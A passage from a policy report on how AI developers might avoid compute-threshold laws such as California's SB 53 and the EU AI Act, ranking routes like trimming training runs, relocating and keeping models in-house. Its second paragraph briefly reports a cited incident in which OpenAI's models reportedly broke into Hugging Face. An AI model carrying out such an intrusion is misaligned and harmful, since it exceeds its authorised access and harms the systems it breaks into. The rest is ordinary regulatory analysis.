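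Under California's SB 53, a Claude model below 10^26 operations doesn't need a transparency report, whether Anthropic kept it small to save money or to avoid the law. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one model was above the threshold. But its duties apply only to models above the threshold.

A serious example may already have occurred. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's models. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. That explanation is uncertain, because McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, so it might have excluded the break-in even if every model involved had been above the threshold.

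### Choosing where to be regulated

A developer can also look for a country or state with lighter rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off for both governments and companies. Countries that set their own rules can pursue their own interests, but companies may move to the most lenient one. Adopting the same rules removes that incentive to move but requires every government to give up some control. Lancieri expects groups of countries with similar interests to try to harmonise their rules, and expects national rivalry to hinder them.

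Relocating achieves little under the laws now in force, because a developer escapes the EU's duties only by giving up European customers. If the smaller developer in the table makes a fifth of its $100 million in sales in Europe, it would lose $20 million a year in sales to avoid $5 million in compliance costs. Leaving the European market makes sense only for a company with very few customers there. Delaying a European release doesn't remove the duties either, though it gives the developer more time to prepare.

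Companies sometimes hold products back. In 2024, Meta said it would not release a multimodal Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main concern was reportedly data protection law, not the AI Act. Kumar and Manning also note that compute-based rules could make companies less willing to release the models they cover. European governments take this downside of regulation seriously, though withholding a model is not arbitrage.

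Within the United States, a developer has even less to gain by moving between California, New York and Illinois, because their rules are almost the same.

For a large company, lobbying is probably a better investment than relocating. Lancieri notes that companies sometimes try to capture the rules, and the French and German campaign for a higher EU threshold shows that governments may argue on their behalf.

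### Which routes matter most

The routes differ in how likely developers are to use them and how much harm could result. The rankings below are judgments, since there is little direct evidence of AI developers using any of these routes to avoid a law.

| Route | Likelihood | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Less training compute, more reasoning at deployment | Very high, mostly for commercial reasons | High |
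| Keeping a powerful model in-house | Moderate to high | High |
| Distilling an unreleased teacher | High, mostly for commercial reasons | Moderate |
| Describing a product so that it falls outside a high-risk category | High | Moderate, mainly for individuals |
| Building on another company's base model | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trimming a training run to stay just below a threshold | Moderate for small developers, low for large ones | Low |
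| Dividing a training run, product or company | Low | Moderate |
| Moving to another jurisdiction | Low | Low |

Reasoning at deployment comes first because developers already use it routinely and no compute threshold counts it. It can also make a model much more capable, at least on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The EU can respond by designating a model, but California can't.

In-house use ranks second because a laboratory's most powerful model is often one it hasn't released. The developer may have good reasons for keeping it private, such as further testing, and may benefit from the uncertainty in EU law without planning to. Andrš's warning that the AI Act can apply to such models gives a cautious company some reason to comply, but no court has settled the question.

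Distillation is an equally common commercial technique, but it is less worrying because a student model is usually weaker than its teacher. Product descriptions are easy to change, and a regulator may learn little about them, as the doubts about who complied with New York's hiring law show. A misclassified hiring tool can treat many applicants unfairly, but it won't cause the kind of catastrophe the frontier laws address.

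Building on someone else's model is attractive mainly because it saves money. Cursor, the clearest example, used far more compute than a company can use under the EU's one-third rule without taking on a provider's duties. The practice would be a more serious arbitrage risk if companies began to build on models just below the threshold and kept their own additions small.

Trimming a training run to stay just under a threshold is the purest form of arbitrage and the one most likely to show up in the data, but a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is barely more dangerous than those the law already accepts. Dividing a run, product or company could hide much more compute. However, the developer has to give up performance, revenue or control, and the EU's rule on reused weights blocks one of the simplest ways of doing it.

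Heavier duties would mainly affect the lower half of the table. A company facing Illinois's yearly audits or the FRONTIER bill's licensed verifiers would have more reason to shrink a training run or reorganise its business. It would use reasoning and distillation anyway, because they also make its models better or cheaper.
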